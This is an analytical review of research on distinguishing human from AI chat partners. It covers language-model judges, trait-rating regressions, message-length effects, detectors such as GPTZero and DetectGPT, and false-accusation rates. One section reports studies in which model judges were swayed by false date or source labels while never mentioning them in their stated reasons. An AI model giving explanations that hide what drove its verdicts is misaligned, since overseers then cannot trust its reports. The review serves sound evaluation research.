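These rules would be sensible against a chatbot writing in its default style, but they fail when someone has told the chatbot to write differently. They fit GPT-4o's mistakes, since it judged the witness with the informal prompt to be human more often than it judged real people to be human.

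In one verdict in the study, a judge was fully confident that GPT-4o was human because it "used texting language, like 'hbu' and 'prob'". The hiker in the benchmark's sample pair also uses both abbreviations, so a judge relying on this rule would decide that the hiker is human on that evidence alone. In another verdict, a judge was equally confident that a real person was an AI, partly for bringing chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving dinner.

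Judges can give the same kinds of reasons and still disagree about the witnesses. In the 2024 study, Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human readers gave very similar reasons. All three most often justified "AI" by saying that the replies were unnatural, and "human" by citing plausible replies and an informal tone. Yet GPT-4 and the readers reached the same verdict only 56% of the time. They apparently had similar ideas of what a human sounds like but disagreed about which witnesses fit them. Some of the similarity may come from how the reasons were classified, because GPT-4o sorted them into a fixed list of classes and had access to the transcript and the verdict.

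Many of the human readers in that study first checked for formality and grammar, but later treated misplaced slang, excessive informality and inconsistent grammar as signs of an AI. Their accuracy rose over the 50 transcripts, even though nobody told them whether they had been right. The new approach may have helped, but they could also have improved for other reasons, such as recognising a character they had seen before.

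After judging 50 transcripts in one conversation, GPT-4 also wrote that it had shifted its focus from grammar to things like humour, emotional nuance, idioms and personal details, which it treated as signs of a human. An AI system can produce all of these when asked. GPT-4 rated its own accuracy at 4 out of 5, but it had been right 58% of the time.

### When the style cue is worse than useless

Segersven and Henttonen sorted the interrogators' 178 verdicts on single rounds of the Finnish Turing test by the main kind of evidence behind each. With undecided verdicts counted as half right, interrogators scored about 33% when they relied on language and style, 57% when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, and 65% when they relied on what they knew about the abilities and limits of AI systems.

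Colloquial Finnish was the most misleading cue. Sixteen people cited it in 23 verdicts, always as evidence of a human. Of those verdicts, 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In one example, an interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves. One witness advised taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator chose the other witness as the human, whose advice was vaguer, because that witness left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form similar to "gonna".

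Language was the most reliable evidence in earlier imitation games, in which people from one social group pretended to belong to another. A language model may not make the mistakes in local usage that human outsiders tend to make, so judging by language can work well against human impostors but backfire against a model. The interrogators also seem to have trusted the wrong evidence. Those who at some point relied on signs of a personal self were less confident in their final verdicts, even though this approach worked better than judging by language.

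The comparison is limited because two researchers sorted the verdicts independently and agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.46) before settling their differences. Interrogators also chose their own approach, so those who relied on style may have done so because the answers contained little else to judge.

The belief that people write less carefully than machines has some basis. In the group chats that Di Maio and colleagues studied, people's messages contained spelling mistakes more often than the AI agents' did. The rate also varied from one model to another, so a judge that learned from one model to treat spelling mistakes as a sign of a human could be wrong about another, even without a persona prompt.

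### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

A language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict, especially when the model gives the verdict first, as in Rathi and colleagues' 2024 study. A judge might cite an informal tone simply because people are often described as informal. To find out whether a feature affects the verdict, researchers have to change only that feature and see whether the verdict changes.

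*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether invented labels affect models' judgements. The researchers asked six models which of two texts was better and why. Each text carried a label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and the researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts. On 100 pairs of creative texts, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text 71 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but never mentioned the date in its reasons. For GPT-4o, the difference was 30 points on answers to factual questions, and it never mentioned the date either.

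Two models often mentioned the date when judging factual answers, but it still influenced their choices. Gemma 3 27B cited it in 46% of its reasons, and the labels shifted its choices by 37 points. For Qwen3 235B, the figures were 57% and 32 points. The judges also tended to prefer texts labelled as human to those labelled as written by a language model, and very rarely mentioned this.

A judge's explanation can also change when its verdict doesn't. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked models to compare two summaries, both with and without labels that gave the wrong source for each. One measure was how far a model's explanation moved towards the false labels when its choice stayed the same. The labels substantially affected the judges' explanations and choices taken together. The judges were more stable when they had to write notes with quotations first, could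 not edit them later, and had to base their scores on those notes.

These two studies show that counting the reasons judges give does not reliably measure what caused their verdicts. However, neither study is about telling people from AI systems. A false label is irrelevant to the quality of a text, whereas a witness's style is legitimate evidence about who wrote it. A stated reason that leaves out one influence may also be accurate about the others.

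The prompts provide better evidence that style matters, because when the researchers used them to change the witness, the verdicts changed too. It is still unknown how much of the effect comes from spelling and punctuation and how much from what the witness talks about. An experimenter could find out by standardizing the spelling, capitals and punctuation of both transcripts in every pair and asking for new verdicts. If Opus 4.6 did much better on the persona pairs, their surface style had been misleading it. If it did no better, the content of the replies would be the more likely cause. The same editing might lower its score on the other pairs, where careful writing may give the AI away.

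### Rating traits instead of choosing a witness

Hasan and colleagues asked six models to judge the benchmark's pairs directly. They also used the models in HAL, where a model only rates 32 traits and a regression gives the verdict. The regression did much better than the models' own verdicts.

| Model | Direct verdict, pairs | Ratings and regression, single transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 77.5% |
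| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.7% | 70.6% |

The improvement is larger than it looks, because single transcripts are usually harder to judge than pairs. If the regression has no response bias, GPT-5's 77.5% on single transcripts is equivalent under signal detection theory to about 86% on pairs, compared with 64.8% for its direct verdicts.

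Hasan and colleagues also made a shorter version using the 16 traits with the largest positive or negative weights. It was almost as accurate, at 77.1%, and they later used its score to train models to seem more human. The score is the weighted sum of the 16 ratings minus 2.66, and the logistic formula from the longer version converts it to a probability. Positive weights count towards "human" and negative ones towards "AI".

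Brevity has the largest weight. Small typos and informal grammar have a weight of 0.71, so one extra point on that trait doubles the odds that the witness is human. But several traits that sound human have negative weights. "Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing" has a weight of −0.73, so an extra point halves the odds. Asking natural follow-up questions has a weight of −0.43. Casual, playful humour has a weight of −0.31, yet GPT-4o often gave humour as a reason for judging a witness human.

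It would be a mistake to conclude that people are less idiomatic or less funny than AI systems. Each weight describes the effect of a trait when all the other ratings stay the same, and many of these traits tend to appear together. Suppose that people score one standard deviation higher than AI systems on a first trait and half a standard deviation higher on a second. If the ratings follow normal curves and the two traits have a correlation of 0.8 within each group, the best weights are

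*w*₁ = (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = 1.67

*w*₂ = (0.5 − 0.8 × 1) / (1 − 0.8²) = −0.83.

The second trait is more common in people, but it counts towards "AI" because, among transcripts with the same rating on the first trait, a high rating on the second is more typical of an AI system. If the two traits were uncorrelated, their weights would both be positive, at 1 and 0.5.

The negative weights have other possible explanations. The traits come from reasons that GPT-5 gave for its direct verdicts, and 35% of those verdicts were wrong. Roughly 960 of the 2,735 reasons may therefore describe what made an AI witness seem human, and it would be correct for such traits to count towards "AI" in the regression. Some weights could also reflect the persona. Casual slang has a weight of −0.22, and nearly half of the AI witnesses had instructions to use slang.

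Each trait's average rating for people and for AI systems would help distinguish between these explanations, but the paper gives only the weights. Hasan and colleagues warn that the weights are not a universal measure of human-likeness and that negative weights make individual traits harder to interpret.

### Do the judges notice the right cues but misread them?

GPT-OSS-120B is the strongest evidence for this view. Its direct verdicts were right on only 225 of the 557 pairs, which is 4.5 standard errors below chance, so it systematically chose the wrong witness. But the regression based on its ratings was the second most accurate of the six. The models' direct scores span 26 points, while the scores based on their ratings span only 10. The models seem to differ less in the cues they detect than in how they use those cues to reach a verdict.

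The ratings must contain information about the witnesses. Otherwise, no set of weights could do much better than 50% on transcripts not used to fit the regression. It is harder to show that the models weigh this information badly, because the two methods differ in other ways.

The most important difference is that the regression learned from the correct answers, while the direct judges had no solved examples. Hasan and colleagues repeatedly fitted the regression to nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, so it could learn how these particular people and AI systems wrote. A much simpler model can benefit from the answers just as much. Hager and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on labelled chats from the benchmark, and it reached 78.5%. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 47%, so the useful patterns go beyond vocabulary.

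The regression learned something that holds outside the benchmark. Hasan and colleagues applied the 16-trait version to 146 medical conversations from another study, half with a human patient and half with an AI one. A randomly chosen human conversation had a 91% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen AI one. But the AI patient was GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, so this did not test the regression against a current model with a convincing persona. The scores were also too low overall, so the cutoff would have been badly wrong. The average human conversation scored −1.66, which the formula converts to a 16% probability of being human.

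The two methods also differ in format, since only the direct judge has to compare two transcripts and explain its choice. Its prompt also tells the model to avoid statements that are "too trivial and obvious". This could steer it away from plain features such as typos, which were among the most useful.

Hasan and colleagues could separate the effect of the answers from that of the format using ratings they already have. All 32 traits are worded as signs of a human, so a judge without the answers could add up the ratings for each transcript and choose the witness with the higher total. If GPT-OSS-120B's totals also picked the wrong witness about 60% of the time, the error would come from what the model treats as human. If the totals did nearly as well as the regression, the direct question would be the more likely problem.

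Even a well-weighted set of traits may fail to identify AI witnesses that have a persona, since Hasan and colleagues do not report the regression's accuracy on these witnesses alone. If it recognised 77.5% of all the AI witnesses, including every one without a persona, it would recognise only 54% of those with one.

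## Does length help or mislead?

A longer chat gives the judge more evidence, but neither people nor language models have been consistently more accurate on longer chats. Separately, long individual messages tend to make a witness look like an AI.

*Conversation length* is the number of words or messages in a transcript, and *message length* is the number of words in each of the witness's messages. The *length gap* is the difference in either measure between the two transcripts in a pair.

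Conversation length may suggest that one transcript contains the AI while message length suggests the other. Hasan and colleagues report averages for the medical conversations on which they tested their regression.

| | Human patient | AI patient |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the whole conversation | 508 | 333 |
| Messages from the patient | 10.3 | 5.9 |
| Words in each of the patient's messages | 20.3 | 25.3 |

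With these patients, a judge would tend to be right if it took long messages as a sign of an AI, but wrong if it took long transcripts as one.

### Conversation length

In their 2024 study, Rathi and colleagues expected GPT-4 to judge longer transcripts more accurately, but found no significant effect. In 2025, Rathi and colleagues found GPT-4o was less accurate on longer transcripts. Hager and colleagues grouped the pairs in Inverse Turing Bench by number of turns and found no steady trend for any judge. The percentages in the table are the lowest and highest accuracy among groups with enough pairs.

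| Judge | Chats | Effect of a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2024 study | None detected (*p* = 0.14) |
| Displaced readers | 2024 study | Less accurate (*p* < 0.001) |
| Live interrogators | 2024 study | None detected |
| GPT-4o | 2025 study | Less accurate (*p* = 0.029) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Inverse Turing Bench | No steady trend (59% to 86%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Inverse Turing Bench | No steady trend (72% to 88%) |
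| GPTZero | Inverse Turing Bench | No steady trend (79% to 100%) |
| Live interrogators | Inverse Turing Bench | Near 50% in most groups |

In 2024, Rathi and colleagues suggested that readers may have done worse on longer chats because of how the chats ended. Interrogators could stop early, and may have done so when they saw something decisive. Short chats would then contain the clearest evidence. Suppose half of the chats end early for this reason, and readers are right about 60% of these but only 40% of the others. Accuracy then falls with length, even though showing readers less of a long chat would not have helped them.

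One of their own results counts against this explanation. If interrogators stopped when they had good evidence, their own verdicts should also have been more accurate after short chats, but length had no significant effect on their accuracy. Some interrogators may have stopped because they were sure but wrong, or bored.

The mix of witnesses could also explain GPT-4o's result. It correctly identified 92% of the people but only 25% of the AI systems, so its accuracy falls as the share of AI witnesses rises. If AI witnesses were 10 percentage points more common among long chats than among short ones, GPT-4o would be about 7 points less accurate on the long ones, even if length itself had no effect. Separate results for human and AI witnesses would show whether this happened.

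The mix of witnesses could also explain the variation on Inverse Turing Bench. Opus 4.6's scores in the table range from 59% to 86%. At the rates Hager and colleagues report with and without the persona prompt, it would score 59% on a group in which every pair had a persona witness, and 86% on a group in which 26% of pairs did.

Persona witnesses may be more common in chats with many turns, because the persona prompt asks for replies of under five words and short replies arrive sooner. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the preprint of the three-party study, reports that the AI systems waited about 0.3 seconds per character. A 20-character reply therefore took at least 6 seconds and a 100-character reply at least 30, so a terse witness could fit more turns into five minutes.

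Some of the variation may also be luck. Opus 4.6's lowest score, 58.82%, could be 10 right out of 17 pairs, 20 out of 34 or 30 out of 51. With 17 pairs, the standard error would be about 10 points, and one score this low among several groups would not be surprising. Luck would be much less likely to explain it if there were 51 pairs.

### What removing the short chats does

The benchmark's 50-word filter excludes a game if even one of its chats is too short, which reduced the set from 1,116 games to 557. Hasan and colleagues explain that short chats are "either obvious or uninformative".

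Removing obvious chats makes a benchmark harder, but removing uninformative ones makes it easier. These effects may roughly cancel out, since the filter hardly changed the live interrogators' accuracy. After filtering, about 49% of the benchmark's pairs had a persona witness, the same share as in the games that Jones and Bergen analysed. ELIZA's share fell from 13% to 11%.

The filter removes the shortest chats, which makes any effect of conversation length harder to find. It also doesn't solve the problem of early stopping, because interrogators in the three-party games could give their verdict before the five minutes were up, and a chat that ended early could still have more than 50 words. And a judge's score on the benchmark doesn't show how well it would do on chats below that limit, which a moderator might often have to judge.

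### Showing more of the same chat

A better test is to cut the same chats to different lengths, so that it no longer matters why some ended early. Li, Han and Yuan (2024) did this in *SPADE* with conversations about hotel bookings, in which the customer was either a person or a language model. They trained three detectors on complete conversations and tested them on only the first one, two, three or four customer messages.

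The detectors improved with every added message on all three sets of conversations. Li and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, a score that averages a detector's performance on human and AI customers and is 1 for a perfect detector. On the hardest set, in which a language model had paraphrased real customers, the score of a detector based on logistic regression rose from 0.61 with one message to 0.88 with four. On conversations between two language models, the score of a detector based on the language model RoBERTa rose from 0.71 to 0.99.

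Some of this improvement may come from training the detectors on complete conversations. Two of them also used features such as message and word counts, so a conversation cut to one message would differ from their training data. The test sets also changed slightly, because Li and colleagues dropped conversations with too few messages for a given length. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

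The detectors had an advantage that a language model judge doesn't have, which is that they had learned from correct answers what the evidence meant. Signal detection theory shows why this matters. If each message gives the judge an independent clue with sensitivity *d*′, then after *n* messages

paired accuracy = Φ(*d*′ × √*n* / √2).

With a *d*′ of 0.5 per message, accuracy rises from 64% after one message to 76% after four. But if the judge misreads the clues, so that *d*′ is −0.5, accuracy falls from 36% to 24%. More evidence makes a judge that is usually right more accurate, and one that is usually wrong less accurate. (Real messages from one witness are not independent, since the fourth "ngl" adds little to the first three, so both changes would be smaller in practice.)

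This could explain the results for displaced readers without any early stopping. In the 2024 study, they judged ELIZA correctly 85% of the time but the most convincing GPT-4 witness only 22%. Longer chats might have made them more accurate about ELIZA and less accurate about GPT-4. Rathi and colleagues report only the overall effect of length, but their data could show whether the effect differs between ELIZA and GPT-4.

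Other experiments suggest that longer conversations help at least somewhat. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), which used older models, judges recognised people only very slightly more often in longer conversations. *X-TURING* (Wu, Wu and Zhao, 2024) found a larger effect with paired verdicts. GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen-110B imitated particular people, using those people's past messages as examples. Averaged over the three imitators, human judges were right 51% of the time after three turns and 69% after ten. GPT-4's accuracy as a judge rose from 44% to 55%, and Qwen-110B's from 41% to 55%. Each average for the model judges comes from only 75 verdicts, with a standard error of almost 6 points, so their improvement is much less certain than that of the human judges.

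### Message length

People who use language models to judge the quality of answers often worry that the models favour long ones. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this preference for spoken replies in *MTalk-Bench*. The table shows how often each judge preferred the longer of two replies.

| Judge | Longer reply preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 56.7–60.6% |
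| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 55.2–59.0% |
| People | 56.5% | 53.6–59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 50.1–53.9% |

Du and colleagues' figures don't generally support their conclusion that the models have a stronger length bias than people. Two of the models are close to the human rate, and Gemini is below it. Preferring longer replies is also not always a mistake. Du and colleagues found that extremely short replies scored badly, while extra length beyond a certain minimum added little.

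This preference may not carry over to judging who is human, because a good answer can be very different from a human one. In MTalk-Bench, people ranked recorded human replies fifth for quality among 11 sources, and Qwen-Omni-Turbo ranked them last. A long, thorough chat reply may be better, but it may also sound like a chatbot.

Brevity is the strongest sign of a human in Hasan and colleagues' regression, and people also say they use it. After comparing chatbots that played patients, 22 of 55 participants said they had considered how brief or concise the replies were. But the regression's statement about brevity also covers a casual tone, so a short but formal reply might get a low rating on it.

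X-TURING also suggests that people notice long messages. To imitate a long relationship, Wu and colleagues had each model write 100 turns of invented conversation before it chatted with a real person for another ten. The judges read only those last ten turns, so they had no more evidence than in the ordinary ten-turn test. But the models' style had drifted by then. In chats where each side sent one message at a time, Qwen-110B's messages went from 4 words longer than the real person's to 14 words longer, and Claude's went from 12 words longer to 17.

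Human judges were then right 93% of the time, up from 69%. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 55% to 64% and Qwen-110B's from 55% to 60%, and chance could explain either rise. Most of the human judges said that Qwen's very long replies felt mechanical. The models may have missed this clue or given it too little weight, but the witnesses had also changed in other ways, such as using more emojis.

A judge can still apply the quality preference to the wrong question. GPT-4 did this in Zhao and colleagues' study when it favoured the longer answer, though GPT-5 mostly avoided it.

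Treating short messages as human is also easy to exploit, since a persona prompt can ask for short replies. Whether a reply is suspiciously long depends on who is writing, so Wang and colleagues have their judge compare its length with what that person would be likely to write.

### The length gap within a pair

None of these studies matches the two transcripts in a pair for word count. Wu and colleagues come closest, since the two conversations in each pair have the same topic and number of turns, but the models' messages were usually longer. In Inverse Turing Bench, the transcripts in each pair share an interrogator and a time limit, but the witnesses could write messages of any length up to a set limit.

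In the benchmark's sample pair, the gamer writes more words in total than the hiker, but the gamer's messages are slightly shorter on average, at 6.3 words compared with 6.6. A judge that labels the shorter transcript as human would choose the hiker, while one that labels the transcript with shorter messages as human would choose the gamer.

Hager and colleagues could start with a rule that always picks the witness with the shorter messages. If this rule scored well above 50%, some of the judges' success might come from length alone. They could also use the verdicts they already have to estimate

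log-odds of choosing A = *a* + *g* × *h* + *m* × ln(*M*ᴀ / *M*ʙ) + *k* × ln(*N*ᴀ / *N*ʙ).

Here *h* is 1 if A has the human witness and −1 if B does, *M* is a witness's average number of words per message, and *N* is the number of messages. The constant *a* measures position bias, and *g* measures how well the judge identifies the human when the lengths are equal. A negative *m* would mean the judge favours shorter messages, and a negative *k* would mean it favours shorter conversations.

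These estimates would not prove that length causes the verdicts, because witnesses who write long messages may also differ in what they say. To test message length directly, researchers could keep the AI system and persona the same, randomly assign each chat a limit of five or 20 words per message, and then cut all the transcripts to the same total length.

The effect of the gap in conversation length is harder to test. Cutting one transcript of a pair removes evidence as well as words, so either loss could change the verdict. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing the judge some pairs with two human witnesses and others with two AI witnesses, with one transcript in each pair cut to half its length. A judge that prefers long transcripts would tend to favour the longer one in both kinds of pair. A competent judge relying on evidence would lean in opposite directions, because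 a longer transcript gives more signs of a human when the witness is human and more signs of an AI when the witness is an AI.

Suppose the judge picks the longer transcript as the human's 62% of the time when it is the human's and 48% of the time when it is the AI's. The average is 55%, so the judge leans 5 points above an even 50% towards calling the longer transcript human, and evidence moves its choices by 7 points in either direction. The benchmark's transcripts would supply 278 pairs of each kind without any new chats, enough to estimate the lean with a standard error of about 2 points and so detect a lean of 5.

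## Do statistical detectors do better?

GPTZero does, but DetectGPT, an open-source detector, does not. When GPTZero saw only the witnesses' messages, it judged 498 of the 557 pairs in Inverse Turing Bench correctly, 64 more than Claude Opus 4.6. That gap is too large to be due to chance, whichever pairs the two disagreed on. DetectGPT judged 258 correctly, which is no better than guessing.

The table also includes two classifiers that Hager and colleagues trained to test whether the chats contain patterns that a simple program could learn.

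| Detector | Text it reads | What it learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Witness's messages | Millions of other texts | 89.4% |
| GPTZero | Full chat | Millions of other texts | 86.2% |
| DistilBERT | Full chat | Other chats in the benchmark | 78.5% |
| Word frequencies | Witness's messages | Other chats in the benchmark | 47.0% |
| DetectGPT | Not specified | No labelled examples | 46.3% |

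### Likelihood and curvature

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The simplest detectors run a finished text through a model and average the logarithms of these probabilities:

average log-likelihood = (1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have an average of −1.54. Language models tend to pick likely tokens, so their text usually scores closer to zero than human text does. The detector answers "AI" when the average is above some cutoff.

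The trouble is that people also write predictable things, especially in small talk. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, therefore compare each text with slightly reworded versions of itself. A second model replaces a few words at a time to produce the rewrites, and the detector calculates

*d* = log-likelihood of the original − average log-likelihood of the rewrites,

using the total for each text. If the original scores −40 and three rewrites score −44, −45 and −46, *d* is 5. A model has already chosen words that it considers likely, so most changes make its text less likely. People choose words for other reasons, so a change is about as likely to raise the score as to lower it, and *d* tends to be near zero. Mitchell and colleagues call this property *curvature*, because a text written by a model tends to sit near a local peak of likelihood.

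*DetectGPT* measured success by AUC, the chance that a random AI text gets a more AI-like score than a random human one. AUC is therefore comparable to accuracy on pairs, with 0.5 as the chance level. For news articles written by the model GPT-NeoX, curvature had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a quicker version that uses the probability of each token in its context instead of scoring many rewrites.

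In their 2024 study, Rathi and colleagues tested both methods on the same 500 single transcripts that they gave to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human readers. Likelihood was right 62% of the time and curvature 69%, better than any of the judges, including the live interrogators. The researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on these same transcripts, which slightly inflates the detectors' accuracy. With 250 transcripts of each kind, a random score would be right about 53% of the time if its cutoff were chosen this way, so both methods detected a real difference. But likelihood was right on only 47% of the transcripts with the most convincing GPT-4 witness, whose messages were about as predictable as a person's.

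### Why DetectGPT failed on the newer chats

Under signal detection theory, 69% accuracy on single transcripts corresponds to about 76% on pairs if the detector has no response bias. DetectGPT scored far lower on Inverse Turing Bench, at 46%, although both studies calculated the probabilities with the same small model, OPT-125M.

Chats are a poor fit for the method. Mitchell and colleagues designed it for texts of roughly a paragraph, but the hiker in the benchmark's sample pair writes only 33 words. They also assumed that the detector could use the model that might have written the text, but OPT-125M is much weaker than GPT-4.5. These problems already existed in 2024, however, so the drop probably comes from the new witnesses or from how Hager and colleagues applied the method.

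The persona prompt may be partly responsible. If a witness writes "ngl" and the rewriting model replaces it with an ordinary word, the text may become more likely, which the detector counts as a sign of human writing. Comparing DetectGPT's accuracy with and without the persona would test this, but Hager and colleagues report only its overall score.

Similar methods also struggle with other short texts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in messages averaging 136 characters. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.68 on these messages, and Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two models, had 0.67. Classifiers the researchers trained on the same kind of message reached 0.96 to 0.97.

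### What kind of detector is GPTZero?

In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe their detector as a deep-learning classifier trained on labelled human and AI texts. They say they chose this design because it performs better than probability-based methods on texts that resemble the classifier's training data. They keep the exact architecture secret. Hager and colleagues, however, describe GPTZero as a token-probability model, like DetectGPT.

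GPTZero is a neural network trained on examples, so its success is not evidence that measuring token probabilities works on chats. DetectGPT is the only detector on the benchmark that clearly measures them, and it failed. The contrast that Hager and colleagues draw between "statistical" detectors and "semantic" language models is also less sharp than it seems, because GPTZero may also use the meaning of a text. Nobody outside the company can tell how much it does.

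Its training data makes the 89% more surprising. The training sets that Adam and colleagues list total about 28 million documents, mostly news and web articles. Only 32,000 are conversations, and all are labelled AI. A classifier trained this way might learn to treat any conversation as a sign of AI. That would make it less accurate on single chats but matter much less on pairs, because both texts are conversations.

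GPTZero did slightly worse when its input also included the interrogator's messages. Those messages are human in both chats, so they dilute the difference between the two. The gap of 18 pairs would be statistically significant if the results with and without them differed on at most 84 pairs, but they could have differed on as many as 136, so the gap may be due to chance.

### What a small classifier can learn from the chats

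Hager and colleagues tested both of their classifiers on chats held out of training, and DistilBERT's score shows that a classifier can learn to tell these witnesses apart. They therefore warn that the benchmark may be less useful for judges trained on its data.

The comparison is not quite fair to the word-frequency method, because only DistilBERT saw the interrogator's messages. A suspicious interrogator may write differently, and DistilBERT could have learned from that. Common versions of the word-frequency method also discard punctuation and capital letters, which would hide some of the persona's habits.

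The low score may also have a technical cause. Two witnesses who answer the same interrogator tend to use some of the same words. If one chat of a pair was in the training data and the other in the test data, the classifier could have learned to associate "beach" with humans and then misclassified the AI's chat because it also contained "beach". This would push its accuracy below 50% even if the vocabulary held some useful information. Hager and colleagues do not say whether they kept pairs together when they split the data.

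They also don't say whether DistilBERT judged single chats or pairs. If it judged single chats, it did about as well as GPTZero, which scored 77%. If it judged pairs, it matched Opus 4.6. Either way, a small model did well after training on at most about a thousand labelled chats.

But DistilBERT saw the same AI systems and the same persona in training as in the test, so its score is little evidence of how it would do against a new witness. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that its classifiers came close to the best published accuracy on texts from the collection they had trained on, but did much worse when the subject matter or the AI model changed. When Trokhymovych and colleagues tested their best classifiers on posts by real Twitter bots, AUC also fell, from about 0.97 to 0.72, though Fast-DetectGPT did even worse on those posts, at 0.54. The benchmark could check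 for this by leaving each AI witness out of the training data in turn and testing DistilBERT on it.

### ELIZA and the persona

GPTZero and the language models fail on different witnesses. The persona prompt cut the accuracy of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 by more than 35 points but had little effect on GPTZero. This may be because Adam and colleagues trained GPTZero partly on AI texts they had altered to escape detection, for example by asking a model to remove vocabulary and punctuation typical of AI. The persona prompt changes text in a similar way by telling the model to leave out full stops and write "fr".

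In contrast, GPTZero did worse than the language models on pairs containing the rule-based chatbot ELIZA. It was right on only 36 of 61 pairs, or 59%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 70%, so it may have done no better than chance. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right on all 61. Even GPT-3.5, which was wrong about most transcripts in the 2024 study, recognised ELIZA every time.

If the ELIZA result comes from the version given only the witnesses' messages, as seems likely, 25 of GPTZero's 59 errors were on pairs that included ELIZA. On the other 496 pairs, GPTZero was right 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 was right 75% of the time.

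Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero is "more of an LLM detector than an AI detector". They attribute its failure to detect ELIZA to its reliance on token probabilities, but the 2024 results suggest a different cause. On average, ELIZA's messages scored as more AI-like than people's for both likelihood and curvature, as might be expected, since ELIZA repeats stock phrases and turns the other person's words back into questions, which makes its messages easy to predict. GPTZero's training is a better explanation. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that it generalises poorly to weaker models such as GPT-2, and ELIZA is even further from anything it is likely to have been trained on.

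GPTZero was also partly right, in a sense, because a person wrote ELIZA's stock phrases. ELIZA's replies give it away because they make little sense as answers, but a detector that is given only the witness's messages can't compare them with the questions.

### Would a combination work better?

The two kinds of judge fail on different witnesses, so combining them looks promising. Hager and colleagues suggest this for future research, but nobody appears to have published a test on these chats. Hasan and colleagues' regression is a partial example: a language model rates the traits, and a trained formula produces the verdict. Adam and colleagues describe an earlier detector, Ghostbuster, which uses a classifier trained on token probabilities. Neither method combines a detector's score with a language model's own verdict.

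Just taking a vote between GPTZero and Opus 4.6 would not improve on GPTZero alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, each verdict should be weighted by its log-odds of being right, which is ln(0.894/0.106) = 2.13 for GPTZero and ln(0.779/0.221) = 1.26 for Opus 4.6. GPTZero's verdict has the larger weight, so it decides the result whenever the two disagree.

The combination can improve only if it uses GPTZero's confidence. Suppose GPTZero gives transcript A a 60% chance of being the human's, while Opus 4.6 chooses B. The log-odds for A are then 0.41 − 1.26 = −0.85, so B is the better choice, with a probability of 70%. This would fix GPTZero's errors on the ELIZA pairs if its confidence in those answers is low, but not if it is high. Fixing all of them would raise the overall score from 89% to 94%.

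### Does a good detector understand minds?

Hager and colleagues argue that GPTZero's success casts doubt on Watt's inverted test as a probe of how machines understand minds, because a detector can apparently tell people from AI without any model of minds.

The objection is a good one against using accuracy to measure understanding, but Watt's criterion was agreement with human judges, and GPTZero doesn't meet it. It detects the persona witnesses that people take for human and misses ELIZA, which people usually recognize as a machine. Its accuracy is still evidence against Watt's view that judging this well takes much the same knowledge as passing the ordinary Turing test, because GPTZero can't hold a conversation.

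In 1996, the cognitive scientist Robert French raised a more direct objection, arguing that a mindless program could pass Watt's test. *The Turing Test* (French, 2000), a review of the test's first 50 years, describes the method. A researcher asks many people odd questions, such as how plausible "Flugblogs" is as a name for a computer company, or whether holding Coca-Cola in the mouth feels like pins and needles. The program then asks both witnesses the same questions and picks the one whose answers are closer to the human average as the human. French thought no machine could match this average without having lived as people do.

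French's program has to ask its own questions, so it could not judge finished transcripts. But researchers could pose a similar challenge with the benchmark's chats by training DistilBERT on the interrogators' verdicts instead of the correct answers. If it then predicted people's verdicts on new chats, including their mistakes, about as well as another person does, this small text classifier would come close to meeting Watt's criterion, though few people would say it understands minds.

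### False accusations when AI is rare

A detector that does well on pairs can still be dangerous to use on single chats. If a share *q* of chat partners are AI systems, and the detector flags a share *r* of the AI systems and a share *f* of the people, then

share of flags that are correct = *qr* / (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 chat partners are AI systems. GPTZero's 77.4% accuracy on single chats could come from different mixes of errors, and the first three rows of the table show three of them. The fourth row uses a cutoff strict enough to flag only 1% of people, with the sensitivity (*d*′ = 1.5) that 77.4% accuracy implies if there is no bias. The last row uses the results that Adam and colleagues report for essays, reviews and other longer texts, where GPTZero flagged over 97% of AI texts and under 1% of human ones.

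| Assumption | AI systems flagged | People flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on both | 77 | 2,239 | 3% |
| Leans towards "human" (flags 62% of AI systems, 7% of people) | 62 | 693 | 8% |
| Leans towards "AI" (flags 93% of AI systems, 38% of people) | 93 | 3,762 | 2% |
| Strict cutoff on chats | 20 | 99 | 17% |
| Results on longer texts | 97 | 99 | 49% |

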